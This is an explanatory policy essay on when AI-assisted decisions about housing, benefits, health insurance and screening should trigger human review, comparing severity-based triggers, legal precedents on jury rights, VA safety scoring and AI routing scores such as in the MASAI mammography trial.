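### What the 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempted systems. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, Parliament and the member states kept it but simplified the information that providers must enter. Registration matters because authorities can only request assessments from providers they know about, and without the database they would have had no list of systems that providers had exempted.

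The final text is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It mainly delays compliance deadlines. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those on the Annex III list, now have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes the risk-based framework as unchanged in substance, with one refinement for AI in products. Features that only assist users or improve performance are no longer automatically high-risk if a failure would not endanger health or safety. The exemption therefore depends on how severe the consequences of a failure would be.

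Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and thinks it still demands too much of high-risk systems. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026). These may make more practical difference than the amendments to a provider that is unsure about Article 6(3).

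### Refusals, delays and worse terms

In Colorado, a person has a right to a review on request only after an "adverse outcome". SB 26-189 defines this as a decision that "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts" someone's access to an opportunity or service, or their eligibility, selection or compensation for it.

Worse terms can also be an adverse outcome. The price, pay or other terms must be "materially less favorable" than those for similarly situated people and reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, or effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" the person's access. Otherwise, a landlord could evade the rule by asking unwanted tenants for a deposit they can't pay instead of refusing them. California's rules cover only the "provision or denial" of a service, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so a tenant there would have to argue that the deposit amounted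 to a denial.

In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law gave a tenant's deposit as an example of an adverse outcome. A landlord charges the tenant a $2,500 deposit for a three-bedroom flat because a tool found too little recent rental history, while other tenants paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for flats of the same size. The drafters didn't explain how the extra $1,000 limited or delayed access to the flat. It would do so for a tenant without savings, but not for one who could easily pay.

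A tenant knows when the company has refused to renew a lease, but rarely knows what the neighbours paid. Only the company can compare the rents, so the tenant depends on it to notice and disclose an adverse outcome.

The definition is weaker on delay, which it mentions only in the clause on worse terms. If the tool offers a tenant the usual terms but leaves the application in a queue for six weeks, the tenant would have to argue that the wait itself "materially restricted" access to housing. The flat may have gone to someone else by then.

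### Health insurance: review the denials

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, which is called prior authorisation. Several states now forbid insurers to let software turn these requests down on its own. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that judgement for a physician or another qualified clinician. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually. Washington State adopted a similar law in 2026. These laws require a clinician to review AI-supported denials, but generally let software approve requests on its own. Unlike a tenant in Colorado, the patient doesn't have to ask for the review.

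Requiring clinicians to review only denials saves a great deal of work. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the federal programme for older people. Insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests, or 6.4%. State laws requiring clinicians to review denials generally don't govern those plans, but the figures give an idea of the scale. If each review took ten minutes, clinicians would need about 530,000 hours to review the denials and 8.3 million hours to review everything.

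There is also a good reason to require review only for denials. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment pays for the mistake, so it has a strong incentive to look for such errors. If it wrongly denies one, the patient suffers the consequences. Patients appealed only about 12% of the denials in KFF's count, and insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of the denials that were appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials may be much lower. Even so, a rule that relied on patients to object would leave most denials unexamined.

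The weak point is again the definition of a denial. If a doctor requests 20 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves ten, the insurer could record that as an approval. California's law covers this case with the word "modify", and it covers requests that the software leaves pending with the word "delay". A law that mentioned only denials would cover neither. Approvals can also do harm, since some patients will have operations they didn't need, but at least the patient's own doctor has examined them and asked for the treatment.

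### Weighing the harm to one person

Colorado's test of whether a review is commercially reasonable depends partly on how badly the decision hurt the person. Two of the seven factors listed in the department's August draft were the magnitude of the harm and whether it is reversible. The other five were the type of review needed, the value of looking at the evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified reviewers.

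No single factor was decisive, and the draft gave none of them a weight. So if a company with 20,000 flats and a landlord with five each refuse the same tenant, the company may have to provide a review when the small landlord does not, even though the tenant is left without a home either way. The adopted rules kept both harm and cost as factors.

The August and October drafts also set a firmer rule, under which a review was presumed reasonable if the harm was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Mondaq reports that the October draft gave food, shelter and required medical care as examples of such needs. To rebut the presumption, a deployer had to show that the review was technically or financially impossible, not just expensive, or that it could not change the outcome.

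In the department's own example, a property company declines to renew a low-income resident's lease after a tool predicts that the resident won't pay. The tool had counted rental violations of which the resident had been cleared. The drafters applied the presumption because the decision was a "denial of housing", without asking whether the resident could find another flat or whether the company could still reverse the decision, as it often could until a new tenant moved in. So in practice the presumption would work much like a short list of subjects, at least for housing.

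In another example, a shop's software turns down a customer who applied for a store card at the till. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and can stop there without considering the harm to the customer.

This may be sensible for store cards, but a company that wanted to weigh harm would lack most of the facts, such as whether a tenant can stay with relatives or has a child at the local school. The August draft addressed this by letting people explain in their request why they wanted a review and attach evidence. It also required the company to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible, which may matter more to a tenant than any factor on the list. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, supported the draft's approach to commercial reasonableness but argued that the department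 had no authority to require the suspension.

### Grids, tiers and a cost formula

Researchers and public bodies have proposed finer scales. Under Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide whose second edition came out in 2020, organisations rate each use by the severity and probability of harm. If both are high, a person should make the decision. If both are low, the software may decide by itself. In between, a person can supervise and step in.

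Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, proposed five tiers in 2019, ranging from systems with little or no potential for harm, which would need no special rules, to systems so harmful that the state should ban them. Neither scheme puts numbers on the boundaries, so two careful organisations could classify the same tool differently.

*How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (Krafft, Zweig and König, 2020) replaces probability with dependence as its second scale, which measures how far people can avoid a decision or get another one elsewhere. A refusal by one of fifty private landlords is less serious on this scale than the same refusal by the only provider of social housing in town. This is one of the more practical proposals because a deployer can count the alternatives more easily than it can learn each tenant's circumstances.

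It is also possible to work out where a line should be. Let p be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, r the chance that a reviewer corrects it, H the harm to the person from a wrong decision, and c the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if

p × r × H > c, or equivalently H > c ÷ (p × r).

Suppose a half-hour review costs $30 and reviewers correct half the errors. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, the most that Nevada's contract for its appeals software allows, a review is worthwhile when a wrong decision would cost the person more than $600. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, that threshold rises to $6,000. The right severity threshold therefore depends on the tool's error rate. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, and losing $600 is much worse for someone who lives on benefits than for someone with a good salary.

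### Does risk vary more within a domain than between domains?

The flat company's three uses all concern housing, but they range from the order of repairs to the loss of a home. Lending likewise includes both store cards and the mortgage on a family's house. If seriousness varies this much within each domain and the domains are much alike on average, the subject of a decision is a poor guide to whether a person should review it. A list of subjects that require review would then send reviewers too many store card decisions and miss serious decisions on subjects it doesn't include.

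In *Taking AI Risks Seriously*, Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection to the AI Act, arguing that regulators should assign risk categories to specific scenarios and not only to fields of application. Their model, which borrows from climate risk assessment, considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what anyone can do in response.

The claim about variation is plausible, but it rests mostly on examples. Testing it would require measuring harms as different as a lost flat, a lost job and a denied operation on one scale, then comparing the variance among decisions within each domain with the variance between domain averages.

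Defenders of lists can answer that a perfect measure of risk is useless if only the deployer can apply it. A tenant, a journalist or a regulator can tell that a lease concerns housing, but can't easily check a score of 47% on a questionnaire or an officer's view that a risk is low. Lists also let companies know which systems the law covers before they buy any.

Lists also rarely work alone. Colorado's law starts with a list, then removes many of the lighter cases through exclusions, the requirement of an adverse outcome and a test of commercial reasonableness. A customer who is refused a store card may still ask for a review, but the reviewer may need only a few minutes. Article 6(3) of the AI Act serves the same purpose. This is a good answer to the complaint about flooding. But the deployer or provider makes most of these later judgements itself, and the more the law depends on them, the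 less it benefits from a list that outsiders can check.

The defence is weakest for serious decisions on subjects that aren't on the list. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and a new area would need legislation. SB 26-189 expressly excludes content moderation. If an online marketplace's software removes the account of a trader who earns a living there, the trader may lose as much as a dismissed employee, but probably has no right under the Colorado law to request human review.

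## Should the trigger depend on what could happen or on what did happen?

Once a rule defines how to measure seriousness, it must still specify whether to measure the worst outcome the person could have received or the one they did receive.

A trigger based on how severe the outcome could be exposes more errors than one based on how severe it actually was, and it is harder to game, but it can cost several times as much. American criminal courts and veterans' hospitals have used versions of both for decades.

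### The two rules

Let M be the menu of outcomes the deployer could choose in a case, d the outcome it chose, s(x) the severity of outcome x for the person, and T the threshold.

- Possible severity: review if the largest s(x) on the menu M is at least T.
- Actual severity: review if s(d) is at least T.

Since d is on the menu, s(d) can't exceed the highest severity on the menu. So with the same T, every case that meets the actual-severity trigger also meets the possible-severity trigger. The two triggers give different results only for cases that could have ended badly for the person but, according to the record, didn't.

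The possible-severity rule doesn't depend on the outcome d, so no decision by the software or a caseworker can take a case out of review. But the rule also treats two cases the same if they have the same menu of possible outcomes. If every claim can end in a denial, and a denial is serious enough to trigger review, the agency has to review every claim.

Existing laws use both kinds of trigger. Canada's impact levels depend on the effects a system could have, while Colorado's right to a review applies after an adverse outcome.

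### Ten thousand claims

Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and denies 2,000 of them. It gets 500 claims wrong, denying 150 people who qualified and paying another 350 too little. Each denial triggers a human review, which takes half an hour. The last column shows what happens if the agency renames 800 of the denials "partial awards" and pays those claimants $10 a month.

| | Actual severity | Possible severity | Actual severity, 800 denials renamed |
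|---|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Hours of review | 1,000 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Errors in those files | 150 | 500 | about 90 |
| Errors in files nobody opens | 350 | 0 | about 410 |
| Hours per error | 6.7 | 10 | 6.7 |

These are the errors that a reviewer has a chance to notice. Reviewers would miss some of them under any rule.

The argument for actual severity is that it puts limited review hours where they do the most good. The possible-severity rule takes 4,000 more hours, which uncover one error per 11.4 hours, and these are mostly smaller errors. If a wrong denial costs the claimant $5,000 and a low award costs $500, wrong denials account for 81% of the harm, and the agency can review all of them in a fifth of the hours the possible-severity rule takes. An agency with only 1,000 hours could apply that rule only by cutting each review to six minutes.

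But someone who gets $650 a month instead of $700 may never suspect a mistake. So the actual-severity rule concentrates reviews on the people who are most likely to complain anyway. Small errors also add up. If a review costs $30 and corrects half the errors, then by the earlier cost formula, reviewing the awards is worthwhile once a low award costs the claimant about $1,370. An underpayment of $50 a month passes that amount after 28 months.

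A trigger based on possible severity can also be applied earlier, because the agency knows the possible outcomes before the software runs. The agency can assign a reviewer at the start and tell the claimant that a person will look at the file. A trigger based on actual severity has to wait for the software to propose a decision, but it can still prevent harm if the review comes before the decision takes effect, as California requires of health insurers.

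The renaming in the last column doesn't change which files are reviewed under the possible-severity rule, since those 800 claimants could still have got nothing. Under the actual-severity rule, it removes 800 files from review. If the wrong denials are spread evenly, 60 of them escape review and 90 are still reviewed. Fewer than 90 are reviewed if the agency renames the denials it finds hardest to defend. With an even spread, the agency's statistics improve because the denial rate falls from 20% to 12% and the review workload falls by 40%, while the error rate among reviewed files stays at 7.5%.

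### Errors that hide themselves

Software can produce the same result without anyone at the agency intending it. Suppose it mistakes a severe spinal condition in a medical report for a mild one and awards $150 a month instead of $900. The agency records an approval. The mistake has put the case below the threshold, and a worse misreading would not have brought it any closer to review.

The trigger uses the software's estimate of severity in place of the real severity, so it fails whenever the estimate is below T and the real severity is above it. Reviewers see the cases that the software treats too harshly, and may correct them, but they don't see the cases in which it understates the harm. An agency that tuned its software on reviewers' corrections would therefore learn about wrong denials but not about awards that are too low.

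The best argument against relying on actual severity alone is that when an AI system sets the outcome, its mistakes can also keep a case from being reviewed. Using possible severity avoids this problem only if the software doesn't also decide which outcomes are possible. Suppose a clinic's software sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, and a nurse must read every urgent one. If the software mistakes a heart attack for heartburn and marks the message routine, the nurse never sees it. The clinic would do better to tie the rule to something the software can't change, such as a box for chest pain that the patient ticks.

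### Juries depend on the possible sentence, free lawyers on the actual one

In American criminal law, a defendant's right to a jury depends on the sentence the law authorises, even if the sentence imposed is shorter. In *Baldwin v. New York* (1970), the Supreme Court held that defendants have this right for any offence with a maximum of more than six months in prison. *Blanton v. North Las Vegas* (1989) added that an offence with a maximum of six months or less is presumed not to carry the right, unless the legislature attached other penalties severe enough to show that it considered the offence serious.

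In *Lewis v. United States* (1996), the Court reasoned that the maximum sentence set by the legislature is an objective sign of how seriously society takes an offence, and that legislatures are better placed than judges to assess this. In a separate opinion, Justice Kennedy added that a conviction for a serious crime carries a stigma however short the sentence. Some AI-assisted decisions can also carry a stigma when the outcome is mild. If software flags a claimant for fraud and the case ends with a $40 repayment, the accusation may still follow the claimant for years.

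In minor cases, the right to a free lawyer depends on the sentence the defendant actually gets. *Argersinger v. Hamlin* (1972) held that a court can't jail someone who had no lawyer, unless the person gave up the right to one. *Scott v. Illinois* (1979) limited the right to defendants whom the court does send to jail. Scott had faced up to a year in jail for shoplifting and received a $50 fine. The possible year in jail gave him a right to a jury, but he had no right to a free lawyer because he was only fined.

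Judges have to apply this rule before they know the outcome, because a lawyer is of little use after the trial. A judge who appoints no lawyer gives up the power to send the defendant to jail, so the trigger works as a ceiling on what the court may do without the safeguard. The same design suits AI-assisted decisions, and the health insurance laws already use it. Software may decide alone up to a certain severity, and anything harsher needs a person first. This keeps review costs low, because the deployer chooses when to go above the ceiling. It does not protect the 350 people with low awards, because they all fall below the ceiling.

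The ceiling also needs a rule for outcomes that become severe later. In *Alabama v. Shelton* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a man given a suspended sentence should have had a lawyer, even though he would go to jail only if he broke the conditions of his probation. A benefits agency could create the same problem by approving a claim for three months and letting it lapse, because the record would show an approval.

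### Should small penalties add up?

Ray Lewis sorted mail for the US Postal Service. Inspectors saw him open letters and pocket the contents, and prosecutors charged him with two counts of obstructing the mail. Each count carried a sentence of up to six months, so he faced up to a year. The magistrate judge refused him a jury, explaining that she would not sentence him to more than six months.

The Supreme Court agreed that he had no right to a jury, but the justices split three ways on the test. Five looked only at the maximum sentence for each offence. Justice Kennedy, joined by Justice Breyer, would also have required a jury whenever the combined sentence in one trial exceeds six months, but thought a judge could avoid this by ruling out a longer sentence in advance. Justices Stevens and Ginsburg dissented and would have added up the maximums. The table applies the three views to Lewis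 and to two invented defendants.

| Defendant | Majority | Kennedy and Breyer | Stevens and Ginsburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offence with a 12-month maximum, sentence of one month | Jury | Jury | Jury |
| Lewis: two offences with six-month maximums, judge limits the total to six months | No jury | No jury | Jury |
| Ten offences with six-month maximums, total sentence of five years | No jury | Jury | Jury |

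The last row worried Kennedy most. He wrote that under the majority's rule, a judge can impose a sentence of any length without a jury if the prosecutor "carves up the charges" into small enough pieces. This is decision splitting, and the majority thought that no rule could prevent it entirely. It observed that even if Lewis won, the government could avoid juries by trying each count separately.

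Kennedy answered that separate trials would at least protect the defendant in other ways. The prosecution would have to present its witnesses each time, the defendant would have several chances to win, and the prosecutor would have to justify the effort to voters. An agency that uses software doesn't face these burdens. It can end a $600 monthly benefit in six cuts of $100, each needing only an automated letter. Adding up separate actions is therefore more necessary for AI-assisted decisions than in criminal court.

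A rule that counts decisions together is harder to write. In Lewis's case, the trial settled which charges belonged together. A rule on benefits would need to define a unit, such as all decisions about the same person within 12 months, and an agency could still avoid review by spreading its cuts over a longer period.

### How prosecutors in New York City avoided juries

In New York State, a class A misdemeanour carried up to a year in jail and a class B misdemeanour up to three months. Outside New York City, defendants could have a jury for either. Because the city's criminal courts had so many cases, from 1971 they had to try offences with a maximum sentence of six months or less before a judge alone. A prosecutor in the city could therefore remove the jury by reducing the charge from class A to class B.

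Brooklyn prosecutors had a policy of reducing charges in selected cases "in order to avoid time-consuming jury trials", according to *People v. Byrd* (1984), a decision of the Criminal Court of the City of New York. The district attorney wanted more cases to reach trial. Byrd's case began as a felony assault. Prosecutors soon reduced it to a misdemeanour assault and, five months later, to attempted assault, though no one suggested that the evidence had become weaker. The judge still found the practice entirely appropriate, because the prosecutor had decided that saving the time of a jury trial mattered more than the higher penalty, and the defendant now faced less punishment.

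Prosecutors were still doing this in 1997, when the court in *People v. Potter* called it a "common practice" to reduce charges on the eve or day of trial and noted that defence lawyers often despised it. In a 2005 case published by the New York Courts, the defendant refused a deal that normally ends in dismissal. The prosecutor then reduced the charge just before the trial, so there was no jury.

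The state's highest court upheld such a reduction in *People v Urbaez* (2008). Urbaez had threatened on the phone to beat the mother of his sons. On the trial date, the prosecutor changed the charge to attempted harassment, over the objection that the only purpose was to deny Urbaez a jury. The court said prosecutors may have good reasons to reduce a charge, such as the victim's wishes or weaknesses in the evidence.

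Whether this counts as gaming the threshold depends on what the prosecutor gave up. In Urbaez's case that was probably nothing. The prosecutor didn't ask for jail even after the conviction, so the lower maximum changed little except who decided on guilt. A prosecutor who wanted nine months in jail would have lost that option by reducing the charge to class B. But in a 1995 passage that Kennedy quoted in *Lewis*, a city judge complained about prosecutors who reduced several charges to class B and then sought consecutive sentences, which let them avoid the jury and still get more than six months.

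Nobody seems to have counted how many reductions were used to avoid a jury. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Legislation*, reissued in 2021, gives about 470 non-jury trials in the city in 2017 and at least 2,666 pending class B cases as of 2018, but not how many had started as class A.

The exception ended for a different reason. In *People v. Suazo* (2018), a noncitizen charged with a class B misdemeanour argued that he faced deportation, and New York's highest court agreed that this was severe enough to require a jury. The court considered the possible severity for the particular person, not only for the offence. This was fairer, but it put a heavy burden on defendants. The New York City Bar Association explained that they had to prove in open court that they could be deported, and that immigration officials could later use the admission against them. The ruling also meant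 that arguably only US citizens could still be denied a jury for a misdemeanour, and only in New York City.

The Bronx district attorney, Darcel Clark, decided not to appeal and asked the legislature to change the law, according to Courthouse News. *Assembly Bill A4319* (2021) deleted the exception, and the governor signed it on 29 December 2021, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021). The bar association had argued that the caseload used to justify the 1971 rule had shrunk, though it warned that the courts would need more staff. The threshold between the two classes is gone, so reducing a charge no longer removes the right to a jury trial.

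A trigger based on possible severity can therefore be gamed. The decision itself can't lower the worst possible outcome, but whoever classifies the case can. The prosecutor's classification was binding, though, because once a prosecutor had chosen class B, no judge could impose more than three months for that offence. The benefits agency gives up only $10 a month when it renames its denials. A law that uses possible severity should make classifications binding too. If a deployer classifies a type of decision as mild to avoid review, it should no longer be able to impose the severe outcome.

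### Veterans' hospitals and the worst case

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US Department of Veterans Affairs' hospitals, had to decide which medical mishaps deserve a full investigation. Staff report over 100,000 mishaps a year, and each investigation, called a root cause analysis, takes a team up to 45 days.

The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* combines severity with the chance that the event will happen again, and gives a score from 1 to 3. A catastrophic event, such as a death, scores 3 even if a repeat is unlikely. A major one scores 3 only if such events are frequent, and a minor one always scores 1. Under the policy that GAO's *VA Health Care* (2015) describes, a 3 always required an investigation, while hospitals could choose whether to investigate a 1 or a 2. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the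 audit agency of the US Congress.)

The matrix measures severity in two ways. If the event reached a patient, staff score the patient's actual condition. If it was a close call, they score the most likely "worst case". Without the words "most likely", almost every close call would count as catastrophic, because almost any slip in a hospital could in theory kill someone. Rules on AI-assisted decisions need a similar limit where the range of possible outcomes is open-ended, as it is in medicine. A benefits agency can list its outcomes instead.

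Read literally, the matrix can require an investigation when an error is caught but not when the same error reaches the patient. If a nurse notices a tenfold overdose before giving it, staff score the death that would probably have followed, and the hospital must investigate. If the patient receives the overdose and by luck needs no extra care, the event is minor and an investigation is optional. Yet the hospital could learn the same thing about its pharmacy from either event. A trigger based on actual severity would have the same fault whenever a bad AI-assisted decision happened to do little damage.

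Investigations fell from 1,862 in fiscal 2010 to 1,523 in fiscal 2014, according to GAO, while reports of mishaps rose by 7%. The rate dropped from one investigation for every 59 reports to one for every 77. It could have dropped because hospitals were scoring events lower to save work, or because care was becoming safer. GAO couldn't tell which, because the VHA had never analysed the decline. Some hospitals had switched to other methods when the score didn't require an investigation, and they didn't have to report the results.

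A quota may also have contributed. From 2007, each hospital had to investigate at least four single events a year. Between 2010 and 2014, the number of hospitals that did exactly four rose from 4 to 10, and all ten had each done more in 2010, between 5 and 14. Officials at the national centre had known that the minimum might have this effect. A minimum can clearly become a target, though ten hospitals out of about 150 are too few to prove much.

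### Who assigns the score

The hospital's own patient safety manager assigns the VHA's score and then has to arrange any investigation. In *Deficiencies in the Patient Safety Program and Oversight* (2023), the department's inspector general, VA OIG, described how this went wrong at a hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. From a sample of reports, the inspectors estimated that the manager had properly flagged only 33% to 56% of falls, medication errors and missing-patient events for analysis. About a quarter of the reports that the manager rejected should have counted as safety events.

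The inspectors found neglect, and no evidence that the manager was scoring events low to protect the hospital. The manager described a heavy workload, unmet requests for staff and a preference for solving problems over filling in databases. The supervisors had no access to the system that held the scores. Events that needed analysis still didn't get it, and the hospital's leaders didn't notice for years. VA OIG (2024) later found that a facility it had faulted in 2022 and 2023, apparently Tuscaloosa, was handling most reports on time and rejecting them correctly.

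The national centre couldn't have stepped in on its own because it has no independent authority over hospitals (VA OIG, *Review of Veterans Health Administration's Multi-Tiered Patient Safety Program*, 2023). In March 2023, the VHA replaced its handbook with a directive that defines a root cause analysis as a review of events that result in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm (quoted in VA OIG, 2026). This definition is based on actual severity and doesn't mention close calls. Hospitals must still complete at least eight safety analyses a year, some of which look for risks before anyone is hurt.

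### Rules that use both kinds of severity

Under Kennedy's view in *Lewis*, a defendant gets a jury if either the maximum sentence for any one offence or the total sentence imposed is above the line. A rule for AI-assisted decisions could also combine the two triggers, with a high threshold for what could happen and a lower one for what did. A housing agency might review every case that could end in eviction, even if the tenant stays, but review requests for a larger flat only when they are refused. Reviewing cases whatever their outcome takes more work, so the agency would do it only for the few types of decision where a hidden error would do the most harm.

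The Supreme Court uses another hybrid when an offense has no maximum penalty, as with contempt of court in some states. In two such cases in 1974, the Court used the actual sentence instead. It held that a defendant sentenced to a total of 39 months should have had a jury, while one sentenced to six months had no right to one. For AI-assisted decisions, using the actual outcome would be a sensible default when a deployer hasn't said in advance which outcomes are possible. A stricter default would be to review every decision in that situation.

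The agency with 10,000 claims could also review all denials and a random tenth of the awards. Its reviewers would spend 1,400 hours and find about 185 errors. If the agency then relabeled the 800 denials as tiny awards, reviewers would find about 41 errors among the sampled awards instead of 35, a difference that chance could easily explain. They would notice the change only if they recorded the size of each error, since about six of the 41 people would have received almost nothing.

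A shortfall rule would deal with the renaming more directly. It measures the gap between what a person asked for and what they got, so a $10 award on a $700 claim counts as a 99% loss, whatever the agency calls it. It would also catch some of the low awards. It works less well for people who ask for too little because they don't know what they are entitled to, or who never name a sum. It also gives claimants a reason to ask for more than they expect.

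All these rules measure harm to the person the decision is about, but a mistake in criminal sentencing can also hurt someone else. If courts modelled a rule for sentencing software on the right to a lawyer, a judge would have to take a fresh look whenever the software recommended jail, but not when it wrongly recommended probation for a dangerous defendant. A rule modelled on the right to a jury would require review in both cases if the offence carried a maximum sentence of more than six months.

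In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on such software, Wisconsin's Supreme Court based its limit on the software's role in the decision rather than on severity. It held that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and it set no level of severity below which the score could be determinative.

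Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that a general right to a human decision can be justified by accuracy, a person's interest in taking part, the quality of the reasoning or the effects on society. People design and train these systems, so in his view the dispute is about when humans are involved. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly one whose predictions come true as often as the system estimates. For the benefits agency, this would suggest spending some of the 4,000 extra hours on better software instead of on reading awards. That may well be a better use of the time, but the agency would first have to learn that 350 awards were too low, which it would never have learned from an actual-severity trigger.

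## Can the AI's own score decide which cases a person sees?

A deployer can also let the software choose which cases people review, using a *routing score*. In a Swedish breast screening trial with over 100,000 women, radiologists using such a score did 44% less reading and found more cancers than with the usual two readers. The main weakness is that reviewers don't see cases where the model is confident but wrong.

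### From a score to a reviewer

The model gives each case a score. The deployer sets a cut-off, usually by testing several on past cases. Software then compares each new case's score with the cut-off and either sends the case to a person or lets it through with a lighter check or none.

The AI's score can measure risk or uncertainty, and these select different people for review. Suppose a lender's model estimates that three applicants have a 3%, 50% and 95% chance of defaulting. Ranking by risk puts the 95% applicant at the top of the reviewer's list, while ranking by uncertainty puts the 50% applicant first, because the model is almost sure about the other two.

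Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the estimated chance of default,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. If the lender sends every case with H of at least 0.8 to a person, reviewers see only applicants with p between about 24% and 76%. The applicant at 95% has an H of 0.29, so the software refuses the loan and nobody checks that estimate.

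Developers can also train a model to answer "defer" as well as yes or no, as in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026). The operator of that model can change the cut-off without retraining it, which is convenient but makes it easy to reduce the number of reviews. "Learning to defer" methods, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) summarises, usually also model how well the human expert performs. A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer, so sending it to a person may achieve little.

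### When is a review worth its cost?

The earlier cost formula, solved for the chance of error, gives a cut-off for the score. Let p be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a review. If reviewers catch every error, a review is worthwhile when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ L.

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $2,000, the cut-off is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the cut-off doubles to 2%.

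The rule depends on the true chance of error, but the deployer has only the model's estimate. Suppose a case has a true error rate of 2% and the model estimates 0.8%. The estimated loss is $16, less than a review costs, so no one reviews the case, but the true expected loss is $40. Over 1,000 such cases, the deployer saves $20,000 on reviews and lets through about 20 errors that cost $40,000 in total.

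An unnecessary review wastes at most $20, while a missed error costs $2,000, so a deployer that doubts its estimates should set the cut-off below 1%.

The cut-off also depends on whose loss L measures. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant $2,000 but the lender only $200 in lost business, a lender that counts only its own loss will set the cut-off at 10%.

Many deployers instead set the cut-off by how many cases their staff can review. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* describes a clinic that tested cut-offs on more than 114,000 old mammograms to find one that would catch enough high-risk cases without overwhelming the clinic. It then flagged 525 women, or 12.7%, for an immediate reading. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes simulations in which researchers chose a cut-off in advance to clear about half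 of all examinations. A cut-off chosen this way still implies a value for L. An office that pays $20 per review and reviews every case with at least a 5% chance of error is acting as if an error cost $400.

### What the reviewer sees

Under *selective abstention*, the software withholds its output when its confidence is low, and the person decides without it. Under *selective friction*, the software still shows the output but adds a warning, such as a yellow flag.

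Abstention prevents the reviewer from copying a doubtful prediction, but it also discards any useful information in it. Friction keeps the information, but the reviewer may still follow the prediction or may treat the flag as a reason to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about unwarranted refusals. For example, a lender might refuse a loan because of the flag, even though the model leaned towards granting it with low confidence. They cite research in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off.

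In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court also required five written warnings with every risk score, a measure close to friction. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means of evaluating the tool and the score has already influenced them.

The software can also select which parts of a case a person sees. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. An AI scored all ten, and a rule chose which ones to send to a person. The rule favours aspects that matter for the final score and where the AI's scores leave much of the variation in human judgement unexplained. A large gap between AI and human scores isn't enough, because a consistent gap can be corrected without a reviewer. If the AI always scores clarity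 one point too high, for example, the software can subtract a point.

For 3,408 conference submissions, human judgements on three aspects, combined with the AI's scores, predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as well as human judgements on all ten aspects. But no reviewer worked this way; the researchers used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, and they say this probably made the results look better than they would be in use. The rule for choosing aspects also picked the same three for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have done as well here.

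The number of cases sent to people does not measure success under any of these designs. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents, therefore treats human review as part of the system under test and includes the outcomes of cases people handle.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two?

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to the usual two readers without AI.

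The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and was calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. Examinations that the software failed to process got the usual two readers, which is a sensible default for any routing system.

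*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

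| | AI routing and support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

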